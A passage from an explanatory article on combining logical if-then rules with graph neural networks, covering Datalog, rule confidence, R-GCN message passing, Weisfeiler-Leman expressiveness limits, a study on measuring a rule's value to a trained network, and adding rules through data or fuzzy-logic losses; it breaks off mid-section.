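# Combining logical rules with graph neural networks

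## Facts, rules and graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Each node has a vector, or list of numbers, which the network repeatedly updates using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. It learns how to make these updates from training examples. A logical rule is an if-then statement about the same kind of data. For example, if Carl is Ann's brother and Ann is Ben's parent, then Carl is Ben's uncle. Combining the two is part of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence, which joins neural networks with explicit logic. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, reserves that name for systems in which symbolic structures with a defined meaning take a direct part in training or inference. This excludes networks that only look up facts in a database.

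Rule-based prediction gives reasons that a person can read, but it is often less accurate than neural prediction and tends to have trouble with large graphs, according to *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023). Neural methods scale well, but their predictions are hard to explain.

### Facts and rules

A knowledge graph is a set of facts of the form relation(entity, entity), drawn as a graph with labelled edges. A very small one has three entities, Carl, Ann and Ben, and two facts:

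- brother(Carl, Ann)
- parent(Ann, Ben)

Each entity is a node and each fact is an arrow from the first entity to the second. The order matters, since parent(Ben, Ann) would make Ben the parent. "Brother" and "parent" are predicates. A predicate is a property of one entity, or a relation between entities, that can be true or false. In person(Ann), "person" is a one-place predicate, which a knowledge graph can store as a label on the node. Graphs used in practice are far larger. FB15k-237, a common test set taken from the public database Freebase, has 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 training facts.

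The uncle rule in logical notation is

brother(x, y) ∧ parent(y, z) → uncle(x, z)

where ∧ means "and", and x, y and z are variables that stand for any entity. The conditions on the left form the body of the rule, and the conclusion on the right is its head. Replacing every variable with a particular entity gives a grounding of the rule. Three entities and three variables allow 27 groundings, and only one of them (x = Carl, y = Ann, z = Ben) has a body whose facts are all in the graph. On FB15k-237 a rule with three variables has about three trillion groundings, which is why rule software searches for matching bodies and does not list the groundings one by one.

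Datalog is a simple language of such rules, in its basic form without negation. Krötzsch, in *Modern Datalog*, opens with nearly the same uncle rule. Datalog normally requires every variable in the head to occur in the body as well, so that each conclusion is about definite entities. A finite set of rules makes a program, and the basic step in running a program P on a set of facts D is to apply all its rules at once. Logicians call this step the immediate consequence operator:

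$$T_P(D) = \{\, H\sigma \;:\; (B_1 \wedge \dots \wedge B_n \rightarrow H) \in P,\;\; B_1\sigma, \dots, B_n\sigma \in D \,\}$$

Here σ is a substitution of entities for variables, so Hσ is the head with its variables filled in. Suppose P contains the uncle rule and a second rule, uncle(x, z) → relative(x, z). In the first round, the uncle rule matches the two family facts once and yields uncle(Carl, Ben). The second rule yields nothing, because D contains no uncle fact and a rule cannot use conclusions drawn in the same round. Adding uncle(Carl, Ben) to the facts and applying the operator again produces relative(Carl, Ben). A third round adds nothing, so the computation stops.

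Two properties of this procedure matter for the comparison with neural networks. First, rules can be recursive, with the head's predicate also appearing in the body, and then the number of rounds depends on the data. In an example from the database-textbook chapter *Datalog*, two rules are applied to a chain of four edges from node 1 to node 5, and they derive the path from 1 to 5 in the fourth round. A longer chain takes more rounds with the same rules. Second, the operator is monotonic, meaning that adding facts to the input never removes a conclusion.

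### How often a rule holds

Most useful rules have exceptions. Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining*, give the rule that people speak the official language of the country where they were born, which fails for someone who grew up elsewhere. Two counts describe how well a rule fits a graph. Suppose that in a larger family graph the body of the uncle rule matches for 50 pairs (x, z), and that for 40 of them the graph also contains uncle(x, z). The support of the rule is the number of matches with a known head, here 40. Its confidence is the share of body matches for which the head is also a known fact:

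$$\text{confidence} = \frac{40}{50} = 0.8$$

The count is of pairs, not groundings. In the rule "a child has the citizenship of its parent", a child with two French parents gives two groundings but one prediction. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues chose to count pairs in *AMIE*, the paper that introduced a widely used rule-mining program, because support then cannot rise as a rule's body gets longer. If groundings were counted, adding an irrelevant condition such as "x has a friend" could raise a rule's support, since each friend would add a grounding.

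People build knowledge graphs from incomplete sources, so they usually make the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, common in databases, a missing fact is false, and the rule is wrong about all ten pairs with no uncle fact. Under the open-world assumption, the rule's true success rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, if the 40 recorded facts are right. The uncle rule holds nearly by definition, so the ten missing facts are probably omissions that the rule is meant to fill in, but standard confidence counts them as mistakes.

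Galárraga and colleagues propose a compromise called the partial completeness assumption, which holds that if the graph lists any uncle of Ben, it lists them all. A prediction then counts as a mistake only if the graph already lists a different uncle for the same person. If this is true of four of the ten pairs, the other six are left out of the calculation and the confidence becomes 40/44, or about 0.91. The assumption is sensible for relations with one answer, such as place of birth, but doubtful for uncles, since many people have several. Ławrynowicz and colleagues give the same warning about friendships and co-authorships.

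### One layer of a graph neural network

A GNN works in rounds of message passing. In each round every node sends its neighbours a message computed from its vector, every node combines the messages that reach it, usually by summing them, and every node then updates its own vector. A knowledge graph has many kinds of edge, so the network needs different weights for different relations. The standard simple design is the relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN) of Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer of it is

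$$h_i' = \sigma\Big( W_0 h_i + \sum_{r} \sum_{j \in N_i^r} \frac{1}{c_{i,r}} W_r h_j \Big)$$

In this formula, h_i is the current vector of node i, and h_i′ is the new one. The inner sum runs over the neighbours of i under relation r, and W_r is a matrix of learned weights for that relation. W_0 is the matrix for the node's own vector, and c is a scaling constant, such as the number of neighbours. Here σ is a function rather than a substitution, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

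To run it on the family graph, give each node three numbers that stand for "is a person", "is a parent" and "is an uncle". Everyone starts at (1, 0, 0). Let c be 1, let W_0 leave a vector unchanged, and let a node receive messages from the entities its own arrows point to, so that Ann hears from Ben and Carl hears from Ann. Then choose

$$W_{parent} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{brother} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

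The first matrix copies the neighbour's "person" number into the receiver's "parent" slot. The second copies the neighbour's "parent" number into the receiver's "uncle" slot. Two layers with these weights give:

| Entity | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Ann | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Ben | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

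In layer 1, Ann keeps (1, 0, 0) and adds the message (0, 1, 0) from Ben. Carl gets nothing in that layer because Ann's "parent" number was still 0 when she sent her message. In layer 2, Ann's "parent" number is 1, so Carl's "uncle" number becomes 1. If the final step counts every number of at least 1 as true, the network predicts that Carl is an uncle.

The first layer acts as the rule parent(y, z) ∧ person(z) → isParent(y), and the second as the rule brother(x, y) ∧ isParent(y) → isUncle(x). All nodes update at once from the old vectors, just as all rules in a round use the same facts, and W_0 has the same effect as adding the old facts back before the next round. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Relational Logic via Differentiable Semantics* (Šír, 2026) connects GNNs to proof trees in this way. The computation of Carl's number branches out along the graph from Carl to Ann to Ben, as a proof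 that Carl is an uncle would.

### Where the likeness ends

Carl's vector records that he is an uncle but not whose uncle he is. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues point out in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) that a network that keeps its results in the vectors of single entities cannot derive a new two-entity fact such as uncle(Carl, Ben). One remedy is to add nodes that stand for pairs of entities. Schlichtkrull and colleagues instead put on top of the network a scoring function that takes the two final vectors and returns a number for the fact. They used DistMult, which multiplies the vectors slot by slot, weights each product by a learned number for the relation, and adds up the results. The sum is the same when the two entities are swapped, so DistMult gives uncle(Ben, Carl) the same score as uncle(Carl, Ben), even though the rule distinguishes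 them.

The numbers themselves also behave differently from truth values. Ann's "parent" number is 2 after the second layer although she has one child, because the layer added the same evidence twice. And the weights in the example came from a person, whereas training would produce something less tidy. Suppose it set the 1 in the brother matrix to 0.6. One niece or nephew would then give Carl 0.6, short of the threshold, and two would give him 1.2. The network would have learned a rule with an extra condition:

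brother(x, y) ∧ parent(y, z) ∧ brother(x, y′) ∧ parent(y′, z′) ∧ z ≠ z′ → isUncle(x)

This is still a rule, though the wrong one. With negative weights, the result may not be a rule at all. Suppose we restore the 1, and training has put −0.5 on messages from friends into the "uncle" slot. Adding the fact friend(Carl, Dora) then lowers Carl's number from 1 to 0.5, and the network no longer derives the conclusion. In Datalog, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Scaling can have the same effect without negative weights. If c is the number of neighbours, a second sister without children halves the message that reaches Carl.

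Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that if all weights are non-negative, the layers combine messages by sum or maximum, and the activation and threshold functions meet some mild conditions, then there is a Datalog program, possibly with inequalities like the one above, that gives the same facts in a single round of application as the whole network does, on every input. The recursive path rules can follow a chain of any length, but a network cannot, because it has a fixed number of layers. Ordinary training does not guarantee that an equivalent program exists. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) trained R-GCN-type networks with unrestricted weights. A rule is sound for a network if the network predicts all the rule's conclusions on every possible input, and they verified that no Datalog rule was sound for these networks,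 even though many of them had high or near-perfect accuracy.

Plain message passing cannot evaluate some rule bodies, whatever the weights. One example is edge(x, y) ∧ edge(y, z) ∧ edge(z, x), which matches triangles. Every node has two neighbours both in a graph of two separate triangles and in a ring of six nodes. If all nodes start with the same vector, a standard GNN computes the same vectors for both graphs, so it cannot distinguish the one that contains triangles from the one that does not.

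### Tasks and settings

Researchers test these models on four main tasks. *Link prediction* means finding missing facts in a knowledge graph. The model usually ranks candidate entities, such as the possible answers to uncle(?, Ben), and scores well if the correct one is near the top. *Node classification* assigns a label to a single entity, such as "person" or "university". *Graph-level prediction* gives one answer for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, is likely to work as a drug. In *multi-step relational reasoning*, the model must work out how two entities are related from a chain of facts, which testers can make as long as they like. For example, given that Carl is Ann's brother, Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Dora's parent, it should answer that Carl is Dora's great-uncle.

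The R-GCN's results on the first two tasks are mixed. On FB15k-237, Schlichtkrull and colleagues reported a 29.8% improvement in link prediction over DistMult alone. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021), a later re-examination, found the link predictor computationally demanding and no longer competitive, but still recommended the design as a starting point. In node classification, the R-GCN reached 95.8% accuracy on the AIFB graph, against 88.9% for the best rival method, but only 73.2% on the molecular graph MUTAG, where a rival reached 80.9%. Schlichtkrull and colleagues attributed the weaker result partly to the fixed scaling constant c, which works poorly for nodes with very many neighbours.

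A test can be transductive or inductive. In a transductive test, every entity already appeared in the training graph, and only some facts about it are missing. An inductive test uses entities or whole graphs that the model did not see in training. The original R-GCN works only in the transductive setting. Its input identifies each entity by a position in a vector that has one position per known entity, so a new entity cannot be represented. The uncle rule mentions no particular entity, so it applies unchanged to a new family. The small network above also applies to new families, because its inputs describe each entity without identifying it.

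A logical rule can be combined with a graph neural network at five points. The rule's conclusions can be added to the training data as extra facts. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, can include a penalty for predictions that break the rule. This penalty requires truth values between 0 and 1. The layers can be structured so that messages follow the rule's body. At inference, a separate procedure can weigh the rule against the network's scores to decide which missing facts to accept. A final step can correct or block any output that violates the rule.

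## Deciding whether a rule is worth adding

People usually justify adding a rule to a GNN by arguing that message passing cannot compute it. For example, if a molecule's behaviour depends on its rings and the network cannot recognize rings, a separate program should count them and supply the number. This argument relies on a precise limit on what message passing can compute, which comes from an old procedure for checking whether two graphs have the same structure.

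### What message passing cannot compute

The one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test (1-WL), also called colour refinement, compares two graphs by colouring their nodes. All nodes start with the same colour, or each starts with a colour for its label. In each round, every node takes a new colour based on its old colour and the colours of all its neighbours, counting repeats. The rounds continue until no group of same-coloured nodes splits further. If the two graphs then have different numbers of nodes of some colour, their structures differ. If the numbers match for every colour, the test is inconclusive.

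Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, gives two real molecules that defeat it, decalin and bicyclopentyl. Both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Leaving out the hydrogens, decalin consists of two six-atom rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl of two five-atom rings with a bond between them. In each molecule two neighbouring "junction" atoms have three carbon neighbours, and the other eight atoms have two. The refinement runs as follows:

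| Round | Colour | Decalin | Bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all atoms | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | three neighbours (junction) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | two neighbours | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | junction | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | next to a junction | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | not next to a junction | 4 | 4 |

Round 3 does not split the atoms into any new kinds. In both molecules, every atom next to a junction has one junction neighbour and one neighbour of the last kind, and every atom of the last kind has one neighbour of its own kind. Both molecules have the same number of atoms of each kind, so the test cannot distinguish them.

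A GNN layer does much the same thing with vectors in place of colours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that if a message-passing network gives two graphs different outputs, 1-WL separates them too. No choice of weights will therefore let such a network work out whether a molecule contains a six-atom ring. They also designed a network that reaches the limit, the graph isomorphism network (GIN):

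$$h_v' = \text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

Here MLP is a small ordinary neural network, ε is a fixed or learned number that keeps the node's own vector distinct from its neighbours', and N(v) is the set of neighbours of v. The sum matters because an average is the same for one red and one blue neighbour as for two of each, and a maximum ignores repeats.

A GNN that can separate two nodes may still be unable to evaluate a rule correctly on every graph. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) identifies which rules a plain GNN can evaluate on graphs with coloured nodes and one kind of edge. Of the node properties definable in first-order logic, a GNN can compute exactly those definable in *graded modal logic*. Formulas in this logic start from node colours and combine them with "not", "and", and "at least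 N neighbours satisfy φ", where φ is another such formula. "Red, with a blue neighbour" is one example. The isUncle rule from the family network would also qualify if it didn't use labelled edges, since each of its conditions is about a neighbour of the node before it.

"Red, and some node in the graph is blue" does not qualify, because no network with a fixed number of layers L can compute it. In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, the correct answer for the first node is no. If the last node is changed to blue, the correct answer becomes yes. But the last node is L + 1 steps away and information moves one step per layer, so the network's output for the first node cannot change.

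Barceló and colleagues studied a remedy called a global readout, which sums the vectors of all nodes and gives the result to every node in each layer. They proved that this is enough to compute every formula of two-variable logic with counting, which permits only two variable names but can express conditions such as "at least N nodes anywhere". In their experiment with the red-and-blue rule on chains, a single layer with a readout labelled every node correctly. Seven plain layers reached about 89% accuracy, when always predicting the larger class would have given roughly 80%. On a real benchmark of protein interactions, the readout did not help (its F1 score was 95.4, against 97.5 without it).

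Barceló and colleagues left open whether two-variable logic exactly describes the power of networks with readouts. Hauke and Wałęga (2025) proved in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* that it does not. For example, these networks can check whether a graph's arrows rank all its nodes in a single order, which the logic cannot express. These results all concern properties of single nodes or whole graphs. Networks that score pairs of entities, such as link predictors, have their own limits.

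### Whether the limit matters on real data

Most real graphs are irregular enough for 1-WL to separate them. In *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, Zopf (2022) ran the test on eleven standard collections of molecules, proteins and social networks. One round identified every distinct graph in eight of them. After three rounds, the test had identified every distinct graph in all the collections except MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, where it identified 96%. In *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output* (2026), 1-WL gave each of the 232,191 molecules in the MOSES collection a different colouring.

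Extra power can even increase test error. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, trained a series of increasingly powerful networks on artificial graphs whose labels depended on the number of cycles. Networks that received counts of short cycles had the lowest test error, and the most powerful ones overfitted. According to their theory, power helps when it makes test graphs look more like the training graphs that share their labels, and otherwise it only adds complexity.

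A rule can capture a distinction that 1-WL misses and still be useless on a given dataset. Yet cycle counts are among the most reliable additions for molecules, even in collections where 1-WL already distinguishes the graphs. The 1-WL limit on message passing does not explain both facts.

### What a rule is worth to a trained network

Sarkar and Paul (2026), in *Pricing Symbolic Rules by What GNNs Leave Unlearned*, propose a different measure. A rule is worth the information about the label that the trained network failed to extract from the graph and that the rule supplies:

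$$I(Y;S\mid T) = H(Y\mid T) - H(Y\mid T,S)$$

Y is the label of a graph, such as "toxic". S is the value of the rule on that graph, such as whether the molecule has a large ring. T is the vector that the trained network computes for the graph just before its output stage, the last few operations that turn the vector into a prediction. Log-loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the correct label. H(Y | T) is the lowest average log-loss any predictor could reach from T alone, and I(Y; S | T) is how much that minimum falls when the predictor also sees S.

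Suppose half of all molecules have a large ring. Of those, 90% are toxic, and of the rest, 10% are. Nothing else about a molecule matters. The trained network has learned a rough sign of large rings, which is right for 80% of molecules, whatever their label. The best that any network of the same design could learn is a sign that is right for 90%. Then:

| What the predictor sees | How often its best guess at the label is right | Lowest log-loss |
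|---|---|---|
| T, the trained network's vector | 74% | 0.573 |
| A, everything the design could compute | 82% | 0.471 |
| S, the rule | 90% | 0.325 |

The rule is worth 0.573 − 0.325 = 0.248 nats to this network. Its confidence, the share of molecules with large rings that are toxic, is 0.9 regardless of what the network has learned. If T already identified exactly which molecules have large rings, the rule's confidence would still be 0.9, but its value would be zero.

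Of the 0.248 nats, 0.146 are information that no network of this design can supply, since even the best one would have a loss of 0.471. The other 0.102 nats are information that the network could have learned but did not.

For a network that extracts everything its design allows, only the first part exists. Sarkar and Paul call the formula for it the absorption identity (they write σ for A):

$$I(Y;S\mid A) = I(Y;S) - I(S;A) + I(S;A\mid Y)$$

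The right-hand side starts with the information the rule gives about the label, 0.368 nats in the example. It subtracts the overlap between the rule and what the design can compute, also 0.368, then adds back the part of that overlap unrelated to the label, 0.146. The result is zero if the design can compute the rule exactly.

Real networks fall short of their design, and Sarkar and Paul call the shortfall *neural debt*, ε. It is the difference between the loss a family of models reaches and the best loss possible given A, or given A and S once the rule is in place. The gain from a rule is then

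$$\text{gain} = I(Y;S\mid A) + \varepsilon_{\text{before}} - \varepsilon_{\text{after}}$$

In the example, this is 0.146 + 0.102 − 0 = 0.248 nats. A more expressive design that could compute rings exactly would change the split but not necessarily the total. If it still learned only the 80% sign, all 0.248 nats would be debt. Expressive power therefore controls only the first term.

To test the first term, Sarkar and Paul counted *ambiguous* graphs in seven standard datasets, using six rules that 1-WL cannot compute in general. A graph is ambiguous if another graph in the dataset has the same 1-WL colouring but a different value for the rule. Before any message passing, up to 46% of the graphs in a dataset were ambiguous, with the highest share in PROTEINS, a set of protein structures. After one round at most 0.12% were ambiguous, and after two rounds none were. Adding the six rules to a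 model that ignores edges raised accuracy on MUTAG by 11.3 points, but adding them to a GIN lowered it by 1.6. On COLLAB, a set of scientific collaboration networks, however, the rules raised the accuracy of both models by about two points.

Zero ambiguity is a weak condition, however. If every graph has a unique colouring, no rule is ambiguous, even one that assigns each graph a random value. Zero ambiguity means that a network could store the right value for each graph in the sample, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will compute the rule on new graphs. The second term therefore matters most in practice.

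Some of the improvement from adding rules can be achieved without them. On COLLAB, rules that 1-WL can compute lowered the GIN's log-loss by 0.052 nats, but replacing the network's linear output stage with a small neural network accounted for 0.042 of this. On NCI1, a set of molecules tested against cancer cells, it accounted for 0.022 of 0.026. A better output stage is therefore worth trying before any rule. Sarkar and Paul also added shuffled rules, whose values belonged to other graphs. These never helped significantly, and on three datasets they raised the log-loss by up to 0.052 nats.

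### The ring term in ZINC

The clearest case is ZINC-12k, a standard set of 12,000 molecules. The task is to predict a molecule's logP, which measures how much better it dissolves in oil than in water, minus a ring penalty. The penalty is max(0, ℓ − 6), where ℓ is the length of the longest ring, so a molecule whose longest ring has eight atoms loses 2 points. LogP is close to a sum over atoms and is easy for message passing to predict.

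For each of ten candidate rules, Sarkar and Paul trained a small network, or probe, to predict the rule's value from T. The share of variance that the probe explains, R², measures how much of the rule the network has already learned. They then added each rule and measured the change in mean absolute error. For a GIN, which does not read bond types, the results included:

| Rule | R² from T | Reduction in error (plain GIN: 0.2742) |
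|---|---|---|
| Cycle counts, lengths 3 to 8 | 0.49 | 0.0751 |
| Triangle counts | 0.40 | 0.0019 |
| Bond-type counts | 0.86 | 0.0054 |
| Number of independent cycles | 0.98 | 0.0068 |

Only the first reduction is significant. The GIN has no access to bond types, but it can largely infer their counts from the atoms, so supplying the counts adds little. Triangle counts are the rule the GIN learns least, but adding them does not help because the score does not depend on them. A rule is worth adding only if the network has not fully learned it and the target depends on it. The probe can therefore rule out a candidate by recovering it perfectly, but it cannot show that a candidate will help. Sarkar and Paul also use the probe's error rate to calculate an upper limit on a rule's value. The limit held in every case, but it ranged from 0.26 to 32 nats, and a label with two classes can carry at most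 0.69 nats.

*Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar test with a different architecture that varied only the cycle counts. Counting cycles of lengths 3 and 4 gave an error of 0.2021, lengths 3 to 6 gave 0.1150, and lengths 3 to 8 gave 0.1005. Most of the improvement came from adding lengths 5 and 6, which are too small to incur the penalty. A likely reason is that a network that already has the total number of cycles in a molecule can subtract the small ones to determine whether a large one is left.

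### Finding the rules a network has not learned

A person chose the rules in these tests, whereas Sarkar and Paul's discovery procedure selects them from a library. For molecules, the library holds about 300 ring statistics along with common counts such as graph size and node degrees.

The procedure first splits the training graphs into two halves and trains two networks on each half. Each graph's prediction is the average output of the two networks that were not trained on it, and its residual is the true label minus that prediction. The procedure uses held-out graphs because a network that has memorized its training labels has residuals of zero on its own training graphs, leaving no error for a rule to explain.

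Next, a probe predicts each candidate from T, and the procedure keeps only the part that the probe misses. Candidates enter both singly and in groups, such as all ring sizes together. The score of a candidate or group B is the amount of the residual's variation that its unlearned part accounts for:

$$E_B = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert Q_B^{\top} r \rVert^2$$

Here n is the number of graphs, r is the list of residuals, and Q_B holds the unlearned columns, rescaled to length one and made independent of one another.

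A group of ten columns will explain more than a single column by luck alone, and the best of several hundred candidates will look good even if none of them matters. The procedure therefore shuffles the residuals among the graphs 1,000 times and scores every candidate again each time. It compares each candidate's real score with its own shuffled scores, which puts large and small groups on a common scale, and picks the one that stands out most. The p-value is essentially the share of shuffles in which the best candidate did at least as well, so the smallest possible value is about 0.001. The procedure then removes what the chosen candidate explains from the residuals and searches again, for three rounds in all, but the guarantee against false alarms covers only the first round.

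Finally, Sarkar and Paul retrain the network on all the training graphs with the first rule they picked, the first two, and all three. They feed the rules into a small extra network and add its output to the main network's prediction. They keep the version with the lowest loss on separate validation graphs. This step is necessary because networks trained on half the data have more left to learn, so a rule that improves them may not help a network trained on all of it. On ZINC, the networks trained on half the data had an error of 0.279, against 0.191 for the full network. On REDDIT-B, a set of online discussion threads, the first rule picked had a p-value of 0.001 but produced no significant gain.

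### Gains on eight datasets

On ZINC, the first rule selected was exactly max(0, ℓ − 6) in three independent runs and for two network designs. With a GIN variant that uses bond types, the plain network's error was 0.1911. Adding expert cycle counts reduced it to 0.1306, and adding the discovered rules instead reduced it to 0.1196. The ring term alone gave 0.1181, slightly better than the set chosen on validation data. Adding the same number of random candidates reduced the error only to 0.1814.

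The result is less striking than it may seem, because the library already contained the term and the procedure only had to select it. In two earlier runs with the same kind of network, random candidates gave lower errors than the discovered ones (0.1118 against 0.1186, and 0.1147 against 0.1173), probably because so many entries in the library describe rings. More powerful architectures also beat this result without any rules. *FloydNet* (2026) lists errors on the same benchmark of 0.069 for a network that passes messages between pairs of nodes and 0.058 for FloydNet itself.

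Sarkar and Paul developed the method on ZINC, COLLAB and molhiv, a set of molecules tested against HIV, then applied it unchanged to five other datasets. The table shows the gain over the plain network from the expert rule (cycle counts for molecules and proteins, graph size for social networks), from the discovered rules and from the whole library. After ZINC, the molecular datasets use ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and the others use accuracy. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

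| Dataset | Plain network | Expert rule | Discovered rules | Whole library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC (reduction in error) | 0.1911 | 0.061* | 0.072* | 0.061* |
| molhiv | 0.7588 | 0.028* | 0.021* | −0.039* |
| COLLAB | 0.7996 | 0.008* | 0.007 | 0.017* |
| *New datasets* | | | | |
| molbbbp | 0.6421 | 0.019* | 0.035* | 0.047* |
| molbace | 0.8084 | −0.001 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| PROTEINS | 0.7786 | −0.009 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
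| IMDB-B | 0.7590 | −0.003 | −0.007 | 0.015* |
| REDDIT-B | 0.9175 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.003 |

The discovered rules helped significantly on only one of the five new datasets, molbbbp, where the task is to predict whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. They also beat the expert rule there. On the other four, every estimate is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

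Adding the whole library did better than adding the discovered rules on five of the eight datasets, and it was the only option that significantly helped on IMDB-B, a set of film-cast networks. On molhiv it lowered the score from 0.7588 to 0.7202, far below the plain network. Sarkar and Paul conclude that selecting rules does more to shorten the list than to improve accuracy. A short list is easier to read and check, and on this evidence it is also safer when nobody can test the whole library first.

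The gain on molbbbp has to be interpreted in light of its scaffold split, in which the test graphs have core structures that do not occur in training. With a random split, the plain network scores 0.954 on molbbbp, and the classical rules (the library's general-purpose counts) add nothing. Across six datasets with random splits, these rules changed log-loss on average by no more than 0.02 nats compared with random noise in the same place. On four of the six, they helped more when the test graphs differed from the training graphs, but nothing that Sarkar and Paul measured on the training distribution predicted how much. The discovery procedure has the same limitation, because it takes its residuals from graphs like those in training.

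### From counts to if-then rules

The rules in the study are all structural statistics, such as ring counts or average degree, rather than relational if-then rules like the uncle rule. None of the tests involves a knowledge graph or link prediction. The procedure also needs an existing library of rules, so something else, such as a rule miner, would have to propose the candidates.

The definition also applies to knowledge graphs. For the uncle rule, S would record whether the body matches a pair (x, z), Y whether uncle(x, z) is true, and T what the network has computed about the pair. The estimate is harder to make because a missing fact may still be true, so the residuals would mix the network's errors with gaps in the graph. Two halves of one knowledge graph also share entities, so unlike two halves of a set of molecules, they are not separate samples.

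Average log-loss also doesn't measure consistency. Suppose a network already gets nearly every fact right but sometimes predicts that a person is their own parent. A rule against this would barely change the average loss, but a medical or legal database might still need it.

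## Adding known rules through the data, the loss or a correction layer

Someone who already has a rule can add it to a GNN without redesigning the network, through the training data, the loss or an extra layer that corrects the predictions.

### Adding the conclusions to the graph

Lan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Reasoning via Jointly Modeling Knowledge Graphs and Soft Rules*, use this rule as an example:

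born_in(x, y) ∧ city_of(y, z) → nationality(x, z)

If the graph records that Mary was born in Chicago and that Chicago is a city of the USA, a rule program derives nationality(Mary, USA) and adds it as a new edge. A GNN trained on the larger graph has another example of the nationality relation to learn from. It can also pass messages between Mary's node and the USA node in one layer instead of two.

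This is enough when the rule has almost no exceptions, as with "if x is y's wife, then y is x's husband". The conclusions are then as reliable as the facts behind them, and the program can apply its rules repeatedly until it finds no new facts. The program should also run on every new graph the network will see, because training on a rule's conclusions does not ensure that the network learns the rule. Morris and colleagues found no sound rules even in networks with near-perfect accuracy.

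Errors spread with soft rules, which a model is encouraged to follow but may break with a penalty. *RulE* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule that people live where they work, which produces a false fact for someone who works in New York and lives in New Jersey. Once that fact is in the graph, a rule that people vote where they live would add a second false fact. If each rule is right 80% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a conclusion that needs three rules in a row is right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A GNN also passes messages along the false edge, so with three layers the edge can affect nodes up to two steps beyond the one it points to.

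Lan and colleagues therefore apply the rules only once per training cycle and filter the conclusions before adding them. They tested this on knowledge graph embeddings, which give every entity and relation a vector and score facts from those vectors without any message passing. The model trains on the recorded facts and the candidate conclusions together, and each rule adds two terms to the loss:

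$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(S_i-0.5)^2 \;+\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}S_i-c\Big)^2$$

Here n is the number of conclusions the rule produced, S_i is the model's score for conclusion i, and c is the rule's confidence. The first term is lowest when every score is 0 or 1, and the second when the average score equals the confidence. For a rule with confidence 0.8 and five conclusions, the sum is −0.09 if all five score 0.8 and −0.25 if four score 1 and one scores 0. Training thus favours rejecting one conclusion over scoring all five at 0.8, and the recorded facts influence which one it rejects. Conclusions that score above 0.99 join the graph, and the cycle starts again.

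The method raised mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, by 2.7% and 4.3% over the best earlier method on two graphs taken from DBpedia and Freebase. But the filter depends on the model, so if the model already tends to rate a certain kind of false fact as true, the filter will let those conclusions through and the next cycle will train on them.

### Turning a rule into a number

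Training follows gradients, so a rule can enter the loss only if its truth becomes a number that changes gradually with the predictions. Fuzzy logic does this by letting truth values lie anywhere between 0 and 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compare many versions of the other connectives. The three most common families are:

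| Family | a and b | a or b | if a then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + b, 1) |

Every entry matches ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1. In the last column, "if a then b" means "not a, or b".

Suppose the rule is that a paper cited by an AI paper is also about AI. Paper A cites paper C, and the network gives A a probability of 0.3 of being about AI and C a probability of 0.1. The citation is a recorded fact with truth value 1, so the rule's condition has truth value a = 0.3. The product formula gives the rule a truth value of 1 − 0.3 + 0.03 = 0.73. The loss adds a penalty for this citation, such as 1 − 0.73 or −log 0.73, and does the same for every other citation and topic. A coefficient, usually written λ, sets the weight of these penalties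 relative to the errors on labelled examples.

One weakness of fuzzy logic is that the value depends on how someone writes the formula. "If A is about AI, then A is about AI" is always true, but the product formula gives it 1 − 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.79. The *semantic loss* of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) avoids this by treating the network's outputs as independent probabilities and computing the probability that the whole formula holds. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, reproduce the definition:

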